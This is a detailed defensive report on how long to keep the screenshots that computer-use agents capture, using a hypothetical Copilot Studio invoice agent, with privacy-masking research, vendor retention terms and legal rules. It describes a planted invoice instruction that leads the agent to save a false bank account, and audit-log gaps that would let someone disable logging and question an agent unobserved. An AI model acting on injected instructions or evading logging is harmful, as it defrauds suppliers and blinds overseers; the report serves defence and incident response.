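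A Cloud PC pool suits the invoice agent, which would have its own account, an Edge allowlist and a new session for each invoice. If the pools are still in preview, a virtual machine that the company restores after each run is a reasonable substitute. Either way, if the ledger uses Entra for sign-in, Conditional Access can require the agent's account to sign in from a compliant machine. Someone who stole the ledger password could not then use it from their own computer.

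## What screenshots record and where copies are kept

Resetting a Cloud PC deletes the files and cookies from a run, but not the screenshots, because by then the agent has sent them to the model and Copilot Studio has saved them in its records. The invoice company generates 8,000 screenshots a day, five days a week, so under the default settings it has about 40,000 in its detailed log at any time, plus those in the transcripts.

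### More than the task needs

The invoice agent needs only a few details, such as the supplier's name and the amount, but each screenshot captures everything visible. To reach one invoice, the agent opens a list that also shows other suppliers and what they charge. The ledger might show recent payments beside the form, including expense refunds to employees. If the agent works on somebody's everyday computer, a message from a colleague could pop up over the invoice. An account settings page might show a recovery code or an access key.

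Many of the people whose information appears in these screenshots don't know the agent exists. For example, a self-employed supplier's invoice can include a home address and a personal bank account.

An agent's screenshots can capture private information that its task doesn't require, which *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls "incidental visual privacy exposure". In the paper's example, a user asks a phone agent to send a beach photo to Bob, and the agent's screenshots also capture other contacts, previews of their messages and unrelated photos. A fixed list of sensitive items would not solve this, because the beach photo is needed for this task but could be incidental to another.

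Participants in the user study for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy tool for web agents, singled out screenshots as the most sensitive thing to control.

### Masking screenshots before they leave

Software could mask the irrelevant parts of a screenshot before sending it to the model, but it has to find them first. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs, in which people had marked the private items.

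| Average across models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Private items found | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Private items found, with type, risk and relevance to the task all correct | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The invoice agent works on a PC, and the models did much worse on PCs, where screens show more text and more private items at once.

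These figures probably understate how much a masking tool could hide, because a model got credit only if its box closely matched the one a person had drawn. A box twice the size of an account number would fail even if it covered the whole number. But larger boxes also hide more of what the agent needs.

Masking parts of screenshots also makes agents less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 970 Android screenshots and found that black boxes reduced the share of correctly placed clicks from 96.5% to 70.6%. Newer models may lose less accuracy.

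CAPED tries to leave visible whatever the task requires. Software on the phone reads the user's request and lists what the agent may need, such as a particular person in a particular app. It then goes through the text, icons and images on each screen, and shows each one, masks it or replaces it with a placeholder. If the software doesn't recognise an app, it treats the screen as public and masks nothing.

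Shen and colleagues tested CAPED by planting private information in 28 tasks and scoring how much of it someone could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. The score fell from 0.766 without protection to 0.268 with CAPED. Hiding only text lowered it only to 0.752, because photos and other visual clues remained. The agent completed fewer ordinary tasks with CAPED, 64 of 116 compared with 77 without it.

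If an agent's model receives a placeholder such as "ACCOUNT_1" instead of a bank account number, something else has to enter the real number in the ledger. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) has the model refer to the placeholder and lets local software look up the value. On Android tasks that needed such references, this raised completions from 8 to 17 out of 30 in one comparison and from 7 to 20 out of 30 in another. The system also leaked 34% to 83% less private data than the closest earlier system.

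A company can mask parts of a screenshot only if it controls the step between taking the screenshot and sending it to the model. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains that API customers control this step because their own application takes each screenshot and sends it to Claude. Copilot Studio's tool takes its own screenshots, and Microsoft doesn't describe a way to edit them before the model receives them.

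The invoice company would find it easier to put less on the screen. If the agent's account can open only new invoices, old ones can't appear in its screenshots. The company can also turn off notifications on the machine.

### The copies of one screenshot

Suppose the agent opens an invoice and takes a screenshot that shows the supplier's bank account. In Copilot Studio, copies can end up in these places:

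| Copy | Who can read it | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's records, if it keeps any | The provider's systems, and sometimes its staff | The provider's retention terms |
| Transcript | Makers with access to the agent, and people with a special viewing role | The transcript settings |
| Detailed run log | People who can open the agent's run history | The log settings, after seven days by default |
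| Exported log or downloaded transcript | Anyone who gets the file | Somebody deleting the file |
| Backup of the database | Probably administrators who can restore it | The backup's own expiry |

The clerk who started the run also has a chat with the agent, and its replies may repeat details from the invoice.

Microsoft has given two accounts of who can access the screenshots. *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft slide deck from the preview, describes them as accessible only to the agent's owner. But according to Microsoft's page on transcripts, makers can by default access transcripts of any agent they can open, and the switch for this access covers "agent owners and editors". A maker who lets a colleague edit the invoice agent should therefore assume that the colleague can see suppliers' bank details. Reviewers answer the agent's questions from its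 run history in Copilot Studio, so they can probably see screenshots too.

Exports are the hardest copies to track. The run history has an option to export a session's log for offline review. If an investigator downloads one on Monday, the file remains on their laptop after the copy in Copilot Studio expires a week later.

### Settings for the detailed run log

The detailed log includes a replay of each run as a series of screenshots. An administrator can turn it off for an environment with the "Store logs in Dataverse" setting in the Power Platform admin center. If it stays on, Microsoft offers three levels of detail:

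- **All data**, the default, includes screenshots.
- **Data without screenshots** keeps everything else.
- **Minimal** currently does the same as "Data without screenshots", but Microsoft may change that.

Even without screenshots, the log records the agent's instructions and inputs, the websites and credentials it used, and the type, position and time of each action. An investigator could see when the agent clicked in the ledger, but not what the invoice looked like.

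A separate setting controls how long the log lasts:

| Log retention time | Value to enter |
|---|---|
| Default | 7 days (10,080 minutes) |
| Maximum | 33,554,432 minutes, or about 64 years |
| Forever | 0 or -1, whatever the unit menu shows |

An administrator who enters 0 for screenshot retention, intending to keep nothing, will keep every screenshot indefinitely. In Purview, 0 has the opposite meaning. Microsoft tells administrators to set a retention policy of 0 days to prevent Purview from keeping the text of users' and agents' messages.

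### Screenshots in transcripts

Selecting "Data without screenshots" removes the screenshots from one record, but they remain in the transcripts because none of these settings changes what Microsoft saves there.

Transcripts have two separate switches in the "Copilot Studio agents" part of the same settings page. The first lets agents' owners and editors see and download transcripts in Copilot Studio. Turning it off doesn't delete any transcripts, and people with the Bot Transcript Viewer role may still be able to open them through Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building business applications. Only an administrator can grant that role.

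The second switch controls whether Copilot Studio saves transcripts in Dataverse. Microsoft warns that saving can continue for up to 24 hours after an administrator turns the switch off, and that dashboards relying on transcripts might break. Older transcripts stay until somebody deletes them or their retention period ends. If the environment belongs to a group with its own transcript rule, the group's rule applies instead.

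Turning off the second switch might also disable the detailed log. In its setup steps for that log, Microsoft tells administrators to make sure transcript saving is on, but doesn't say what happens if it is off. If the log does depend on transcript saving, a company can't have the log without also keeping screenshots in transcripts. An administrator can find out by turning off transcript saving in a test environment and running the agent once.

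If the log stops, the company could leave saving on, restrict who can read the transcripts and delete them sooner. The seven-day default applies only to the detailed log, so the administrator has to check the transcripts' retention period separately.

Information from screenshots can remain in a transcript after the images are removed. The transcript also includes the model's reasoning at each step, which might mention a supplier's account number that appeared on screen.

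### Audit records in Purview

Microsoft Purview's audit log is a separate record of who did what. When a clerk uses an agent, the log entry includes the time, the user and an ID for the transcript, but not the conversation. Another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, uses the entry to try to retrieve the conversation. Compliance staff may therefore be able to read it without any role in Copilot Studio.

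Computer use runs appear in Purview, labeled CUAOperation, only if an administrator turns on "Send audit logs to Microsoft Purview". This setting is independent of the log's level of detail and retention time, so an administrator should open a few entries to see how much of a run they contain.

According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), audit data about agent administration lasts up to 180 days, or up to 365 with Microsoft's E5 licence. A company could therefore find out who changed the invoice agent in March long after deleting that month's screenshots.

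Administrators can also export data about agents' runs to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gave July 15, 2026 as the preview date for this feature. The export creates another record, with its own set of people who can read it, and the company should check what that record contains before turning on the feature for an agent that handles bank details.

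### Retention at other vendors

ChatGPT and Claude in Chrome keep an agent's work with the user's conversation, so anyone who gets into the user's account may be able to see it. The retention periods in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT agent*, and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* and *API and data retention*.

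| Product | How long the vendor keeps screenshots |
|---|---|
| Cloud browser in ChatGPT | Probably until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days |
| Claude in Chrome, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the conversation, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API, standard terms | Up to 30 days |
| Claude API, zero data retention | Not after the reply, with exceptions |
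| Amazon's AgentCore Browser | 30 days for session data, in AWS's 2025 guide |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has replaced the ChatGPT agent with a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no separate retention period for screenshots. It applies the user's ordinary data controls to information from websites, so screenshots are probably kept under the same rules as chats.

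Deleting a chat may not delete every screenshot. ChatGPT can save files separately in areas called Library and Space, and OpenAI says these files can include screenshots. They stay there unless the user also deletes them, and ChatGPT sometimes offers a checkbox to do this. Backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

Enterprise workspace owners can set an automatic retention period, but OpenAI's stated minimum is 90 days. An organisation that wants screenshots deleted sooner would have to rely on users to delete their chats.

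OpenAI said that a limited number of its staff and contractors could view the retired agent's screenshots to investigate abuse, answer support requests or handle legal matters. They could also view them to improve OpenAI's models, unless the user had opted out. OpenAI excluded business customers' data from training by default. These customers' compliance records included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, so a screenshot could be the only evidence of what it had clicked.

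#### Anthropic

With Claude in Chrome, everything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that users can reopen saved side panel sessions on their other devices. When Claude works without asking for approval, an automated safety check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Deleting the conversation may not delete this copy.

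In its API terms, Anthropic says that computer use screenshots are stored in the customer's environment and not by Anthropic, but also that it deletes them from its own systems within 30 days. These statements seem to conflict, probably because the customer's application takes and stores the screenshots but also sends them to Claude with each request. Under the standard terms, Anthropic can keep those requests for a time.

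Under zero data retention, which is available to eligible customers, Anthropic stores nothing after Claude replies, except to comply with the law or address misuse. If Anthropic flags a session, it may keep the contents for up to two years. The arrangement doesn't cover the ordinary Claude apps for teams and enterprises, or screenshots that the customer's own application saves.

Whether a customer can get zero retention has also depended on the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with mandatory 30-day retention so that it could detect misuse spread over many requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out zero retention wherever a customer could access the models subject to this requirement.

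*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that regulated companies had objected to the requirement and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. It plans to move the monitoring data into customer-controlled cloud storage.

In October, Anthropic still excluded Covered Models from zero retention for computer use. A company that depends on zero retention should check the terms for the exact model it uses, and again before switching models.

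#### Amazon and Google

Amazon Nova Act is a service for building browser agents. According to AWS's *Data encryption in Amazon Nova Act*, it temporarily stores the prompt, the screenshots and the agent's response to keep track of a task, and encrypts them.

Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, lets customers choose how long it keeps data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the choice applies only in the Region (a group of Amazon's data centres) where the customer makes it, and each model's default applies elsewhere. If a customer has chosen zero retention and calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request, so switching to such a model causes an error instead of leaving a copy the customer doesn't know about.

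Companies can also use Claude through Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic says its API arrangements don't apply there or on Bedrock, and refers customers to the cloud provider's retention terms.

### Events missing from the audit log

A company might decide to stop keeping screenshots and rely on the audit log. In 2025, Copilot Studio's audit log was incomplete. In Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describe four kinds of change to an agent that left no record, although Microsoft had documented all of them as logged:

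- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing whether it sends logs to Application Insights
- sharing it with other people
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have used this gap to steal data by removing the sign-in requirement, turning off the Application Insights logs, publishing the agent and then questioning it anonymously. Copilot Studio would not have recorded an audit event for the conversation either, because it does so only for signed-in users.

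Datadog reported the problem on September 2, 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by October 5, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. But when Datadog tested again in November, the sign-in and Application Insights events were missing. Microsoft worked on another fix, and afterward one of the two appeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce it. Datadog still saw the problem when it published its findings that month.

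The finding shows that Microsoft's list of logged events is not enough to rely on, and that results from a test last year may no longer hold. It doesn't show that CUAOperation entries go missing, because the records involved were of changes to agents, not of computer use runs.

The invoice company can repeat Datadog's method before it drops any screenshots. An administrator makes each of the four changes to a test copy of the agent, has a clerk run it on an invoice with known values, waits 24 hours and searches Purview for every step. The clerk should start the run the way clerks normally do, because Microsoft leaves some channels out of the log and records activity only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. The administrator should also change the screenshot setting during the test. If that leaves no entry, someone who wants to hide what the agent did could turn screenshots off without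 being identified.

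## How long to keep screenshots

Even a complete audit log doesn't show what was on the screen, so an investigator may need screenshots to learn why the invoice agent entered a false bank account. But those screenshots also show suppliers' bank details, and a thief could steal every image the company keeps.

### What each purpose needs

Companies mostly keep screenshots to fix faults, settle disputes, investigate intrusions or meet a legal duty. Images aren't always the best evidence for these.

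| Purpose | What someone needs to find out | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Why the agent did the wrong thing | Screenshots of the failed run |
| Disputed transaction | What the invoice asked for and what the agent entered | The invoice file and the ledger's change history |
| Suspected intrusion | When it began, and which accounts and sites it involved | Action logs, then screenshots of the suspicious runs |
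| Legal duty | Whatever the law names | Usually a record of events |

Debugging depends most on images. Microsoft gives the example of a run that makes an unexpected update. The team can't tell whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up, and replaying the screenshots can show which happened. But a maker usually hears about a failed run within days, and screenshots of successful runs rarely help with debugging.

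In a dispute, the original document is often better evidence than a picture of it. If a supplier complains that the company paid the wrong amount, the invoice file shows what the supplier asked for, and the ledger's history shows what the agent entered. Tax law probably requires the company to keep both for years anyway. The invoice file also contains any hidden text, which might be too faint to read in a screenshot. The company needs its own copy of the file because a dishonest supplier could replace the one on suppliers.example after the run.

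The action log is the place to start investigating a suspected intrusion. Software can search it in seconds for every run that opened collector.example, whereas nobody could look through tens of thousands of screenshots.

An action log entry for a left click at (412, 630) doesn't show whether the button there was "Save" or "Delete". The ledger's own history should show any change the click made to it, but if the agent only viewed something, such as a competitor's invoice, the company may need the screenshot or the website operator's records.

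### How many images the company holds

The number of images in the log at any time is:

images held = runs per day × images per run × days kept

At the default of seven days, the invoice agent's log holds 200 × 40 × 7 = 56,000 images. At 180 days it holds 1,440,000. The formula assumes that the agent runs every day, so a company that works five days a week holds about five-sevenths as many:

| Days kept | Running every day | Five-day week |
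|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56,000 | 40,000 |
| 14 | 112,000 | 80,000 |
| 60 | 480,000 | 343,000 |
| 180 | 1,440,000 | 1,029,000 |

These totals count one copy of each image, and the transcripts may hold another.

An attacker who can read the log gets both the stored screenshots and new ones as they arrive, so a short retention period limits a theft but can't prevent it. If nobody notices for 14 days and the agent runs every day, the attacker can collect 21 days' worth under the 7-day default, or 168,000 images. With 180-day retention, the attacker can collect 1,552,000.

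The number of images also overstates how much more information a longer retention period exposes, because the 40 images from one run mostly show the same invoice. Suppose the company has 4,300 suppliers that each send one invoice a month, or about 200 invoices per working day. After a week, the log contains the bank details of about 1,000 suppliers. After a month, it contains nearly all of them, and keeping images longer adds prices and dates but few new accounts. A short retention period therefore protects bank details only if it is well under a month.

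Keeping fewer images per run can help more than keeping them for less time. Three images might be enough for most disputes: the invoice, the completed form just before the agent saves it, and the confirmation. Keeping those three from each run for 60 days would mean storing 36,000 images, fewer than the default holds after a week. Microsoft doesn't document a way to keep only selected images in Copilot Studio, but a company that builds its own agent on an API can do it.

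### How long attacks go unnoticed

A screenshot is useful in an investigation only if it still exists when the investigation starts. Security companies measure dwell time, the number of days between an attacker gaining access and someone detecting the intrusion.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs at the victim company.

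A median of 14 days means that at least half of the intrusions had lasted 14 days or more when someone noticed them. A seven-day log would have lost the start of all of those, and of any others that had lasted more than seven days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also reports that the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell slightly from 2024 to 2025.

In the invoice agent's case, an investigator most needs the screenshots from the start of the attack, because they show the invoice that contained the injection. Screenshots from the last seven days could still help if the attacker put the same text on every invoice.

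Mandiant's cases were mostly break-ins to company networks, so the figures may not fit a hijacked agent. A company can make a better estimate from its own work. Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's account on suppliers.example and plants an instruction on one invoice:

- **March 2:** The agent reads the invoice and saves a false bank account in the ledger.
- **March 9:** Copilot Studio deletes the detailed log of that run, including its screenshots.
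- **April 1:** The company pays the invoice, which was due in 30 days.
- **April 15:** The supplier asks where its money is.
- **April 20:** The company traces the payment to the agent and looks for the log.

The log was deleted six weeks before anyone needed it. Unless the transcript was kept longer, the company can no longer see what was on the agent's screen.

Screenshots need to be kept for at least as long as it takes somebody to notice a problem and then stop the deletion. In this example that is 44 + 5 = 49 days, so keeping them for 60 days would leave a small margin.

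A company can keep screenshots for less time if it notices false bank accounts sooner. If an employee checks every new or changed account each Friday against details already on file, a false one goes unnoticed for about seven days at most. Adding five days to react gives 12, so keeping screenshots for 14 days would be enough. The check might also catch the false account before the company pays.

That assumes the check works, but in 48% of Mandiant's investigations the organisation first learned of the intrusion from someone else, including 14% in which the attackers announced it. A company that doubts its own checks has a reason to keep screenshots long enough for suppliers to complain.

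No practical retention period covers every intrusion. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a system, lasted 393 days on average. Zero Hunt's *Mandiant Says Dwell Time Is 14 Days. UNMC's Was 858* (2026), a security company's blog post, describes unauthorised access at the University of Nebraska Medical Center that lasted 858 days. Keeping the invoice agent's screenshots that long would mean storing 6.9 million images.

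Kutscher recommends keeping logs from networks, servers and sign-in systems for well over 90 days. These logs are mostly text, so the recommendation supports keeping an agent's action log for a long time but is little help in deciding how long to keep its screenshots.

Keeping no log is also risky. Mandiant warns that an organisation that can't prove how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst and disclose it. The invoice company could have to tell all 4,300 suppliers that someone may have seen their invoices. If an action log tied the suspicious activity to 12 runs, the company could notify far fewer of them.

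### What the law requires

The main rules differ in whether they cover screenshots at all.

| Rule | Does it cover screenshots? | How long |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if they show personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Payment-card standard: card numbers | Yes | As long as a documented need lasts |
| Payment-card standard: security codes and PINs | Yes | Not after the bank authorises the payment |
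| HIPAA | Yes, if they show identifiable health information | No set period for images |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It names events, not images | At least six months, starting in 2027 or 2028 |

#### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes. Its data minimisation principle limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes, and its storage limitation principle requires organisations to stop keeping the data in identifiable form once it is no longer needed for them. Both principles apply to images as well as text. The invoice agent's screenshots contain personal data because they show self-employed suppliers' bank account details.

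The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *How long should personal data be held*, so length alone doesn't determine whether keeping screenshots for seven or 60 days is lawful. In *The principle of retention limitation*, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, quotes the GDPR's preamble, under which organisations should keep the period to a "strict minimum" and set time limits for deletion or regular review. Keeping logs forever, which Copilot Studio allows, would be hard to defend under that standard.

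The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a case similar to keeping screenshots for debugging. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customers' data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. In October 2022, the court ruled that this was compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*. But Digi had to erase the copy once it had finished the tests and corrections, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. By the same reasoning, a company may keep screenshots of a failed run to find the fault but should delete them after fixing it.

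#### Payment cards

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data, usually through their contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are digital images containing cardholder data and/or sensitive authentication data included* confirms that the standard covers images. Companies must make card numbers in stored images unreadable or protect them with a substitute measure that meets the standard.

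The rule for security codes and PINs is stricter. A company may not store them after the bank authorises the payment, even encrypted. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD)* explains that a thief could match a code stolen from one shop with a card number stolen from another, for example through the customer's email address. A log that deletes screenshots after seven days would still break the rule if even one screenshot showed a security code.

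Recorded phone calls raise the same problem when a customer reads out a card's security code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?* tells companies to keep the code out of the recording or, if they can't, to delete it as soon as the bank authorises the payment. Pausing the recording is harder for an agent that needs screenshots to see what it is doing, so it is better to keep the agent off pages that ask for the code. For repeat purchases, a shop can often charge a card on file without the code.

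The invoice agent handles bank accounts rather than cards, so the standard applies to it only if a card number appears on an invoice.

#### Health data

The GDPR puts health data in a special category with stricter conditions for use, but doesn't set a separate retention period for it. In the United States, HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers identifiable health information in any form, including screenshots. Its security rule requires hospitals to record activity in the systems that hold this information, but doesn't require screenshots. The rule also requires hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years, and some hospitals apply that period to activity logs as a precaution. Other laws set retention periods for medical records, but a screenshot of a record is normally a duplicate.

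#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that enters invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably is.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The same minimum applies to the system's provider (Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

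These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

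Neither the provider's nor the deployer's duty mentions screenshots. Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the data that led to a match. The natural reading is that other systems must record events but don't need to keep a picture of every screen.

A regulator could instead argue that screenshots are part of the automatically generated logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep. The article makes an exception where other law, especially data protection law, requires something different, so a deployer could answer that the GDPR requires earlier deletion. The deployer can avoid this dispute by leaving images out of the long-term log from the start.

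A retention setting of 180 days is slightly too short to cover six calendar months, which last between 181 and 184 days. A setting of 190 days would be safe.

The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep data. This power mainly applies to vendors that develop both the model and the system built on it. An invoice company is unlikely to receive such an order, but its vendor might, and could then have to keep data longer than its usual terms specify.

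### Setting the periods

An organisation can work through these decisions for each agent:

1. Classify the workflow by what appears on its screens and what the agent can change.
2. Choose the level of detail. Record images only if they answer a question that the original documents and action logs can't.
3. Set one period for images, based on how soon someone would notice a problem, and a longer one for action logs.
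4. Decide who can stop the deletion after an incident or for a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or official inquiry.
5. Limit who can view the images. Makers and editors don't need access to every run just because they can change the agent.
6. Check that each copy disappears on time.

Copilot Studio's detailed log has a single retention time for both images and actions. A company that wants to keep images for 14 days and actions for a year would have to send the action records somewhere else, such as Purview, and check that they contain enough detail. The settings also apply to a whole environment, so agents that need different retention periods have to be in separate environments.

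If three runs look suspicious after an incident, Microsoft's export option lets an investigator save just those logs, with about 120 images in total, without extending the retention time for everything. Exporting first is best even if an administrator also plans to extend the retention time, because the new setting may not save images that are about to expire. The exported files need restricted access and a date on which someone decides whether to delete them.

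Attackers may also try to destroy the evidence. Mandiant has seen intruders clear logs, and recommends sending logs to central storage immediately and raising an alert if they unexpectedly stop arriving. For the invoice agent, a run that changes the ledger without leaving a log, or any change to the retention period, should trigger an alert.

To check that screenshots are deleted, the company can run the agent on an invented invoice from a supplier with an unusual name. The day after the screenshots should have expired, someone searches the run history, transcripts, central log store and any export folders for that run. Backups may take longer, so they need a later check. For card data, the copy of the payment-card standard in WithPCI's *Account data storage is kept to a minimum* requires a retention policy to cover every place where a company stores account data.

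### Three agents

The periods below are examples. They depend on assumptions about each agent's work, and a company with different facts could reasonably choose others.

| Agent | Images per day | Keep images for | Images held | Keep action logs for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 8,000 | 14 days | 112,000 | 1 year |
| Public-website research agent | 5,000 | 30 days | 150,000 | 90 days |
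| Patient-records agent | 3,000 | Not kept in routine runs | 0 | At least 190 days |

#### The invoice agent

Keeping screenshots for fourteen days is enough if the company checks new and changed bank accounts every week and keeps its own copy of each invoice. Keeping action logs for a year covers the 122-day median for espionage and provides records for the company's annual audit.

Without the weekly check, the company should keep images for 60 days, because its first warning would probably be a supplier's complaint. The company would then hold images of nearly every supplier's bank account. The weekly check takes some staff time, but it is the better choice because it leaves much less to steal.

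Some companies could keep screenshots for less than 14 days. If a clerk phones the supplier before the agent saves any changed account, screenshots matter less for catching fraud and serve mainly for debugging, so the seven-day default might be enough.

#### The public-website research agent

Suppose a second agent collects published prices from public websites. It isn't signed in to anything, runs 50 times a day and takes 100 screenshots per run. Thieves would gain little from the screenshots, and keeping them for 30 days gives analysts time to question a strange price. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't reach any accounts, so keeping action logs for 90 days should be enough.

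The case for keeping some images longer is stronger here than for the invoice agent, because web pages change and a screenshot may be the only proof that a competitor advertised a certain price in March. But the company needs to keep only the image that shows the price. Keeping one per run for a year would add 18,250 images, compared with 1,825,000 if it kept them all.

A shorter period makes sense if the pages contain personal data. The GDPR applies to personal data even when it is already public, so the company needs a better reason to keep screenshots of staff directories or customer reviews than screenshots of price lists. The company should also reconsider the period if anyone gives the agent a login.

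#### The patient-records agent

A third agent copies test results from a laboratory's website into a hospital's record system. It runs 100 times a day and takes 30 screenshots per run, so keeping them for the default seven days would mean storing 21,000 images of patients' results. If the images were stolen, patients couldn't change their diagnoses the way a supplier can change a bank account number.

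The hospital doesn't need to keep routine screenshots because both systems keep their own records. If a doctor doubts a result, staff can compare the laboratory's original with the entry in the patient's record and correct the entry if it is wrong. To find out why the agent made a mistake, its maker can repeat the task with an invented patient.

A hospital should keep action logs much longer than screenshots, since the Nebraska case shows how late it might discover an intrusion. Keeping them for 190 days also meets the AI Act's minimum if the agent is high-risk. Copying results probably doesn't make an agent high-risk, but deciding which emergency patients to treat first would. A hospital in the United States might keep the logs for six years in case HIPAA requires it.

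Images are worth keeping because a mistake could hurt someone, and staff may not be able to reproduce it with an invented patient if it depends on, say, an unusually long name or a rare test. A reasonable compromise is to keep images for two days during the first month, while a nurse checks every entry against the original. The hospital would then hold 6,000 images instead of 21,000, and would delete them all when the trial ended.

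In Copilot Studio, the hospital would also have to stop saving transcripts, which include screenshots, and then test the agent on an invented patient's record to confirm that the action log still works. If the log doesn't work, the hospital should choose a product that can record actions without images before it lets the agent open a real patient's record.
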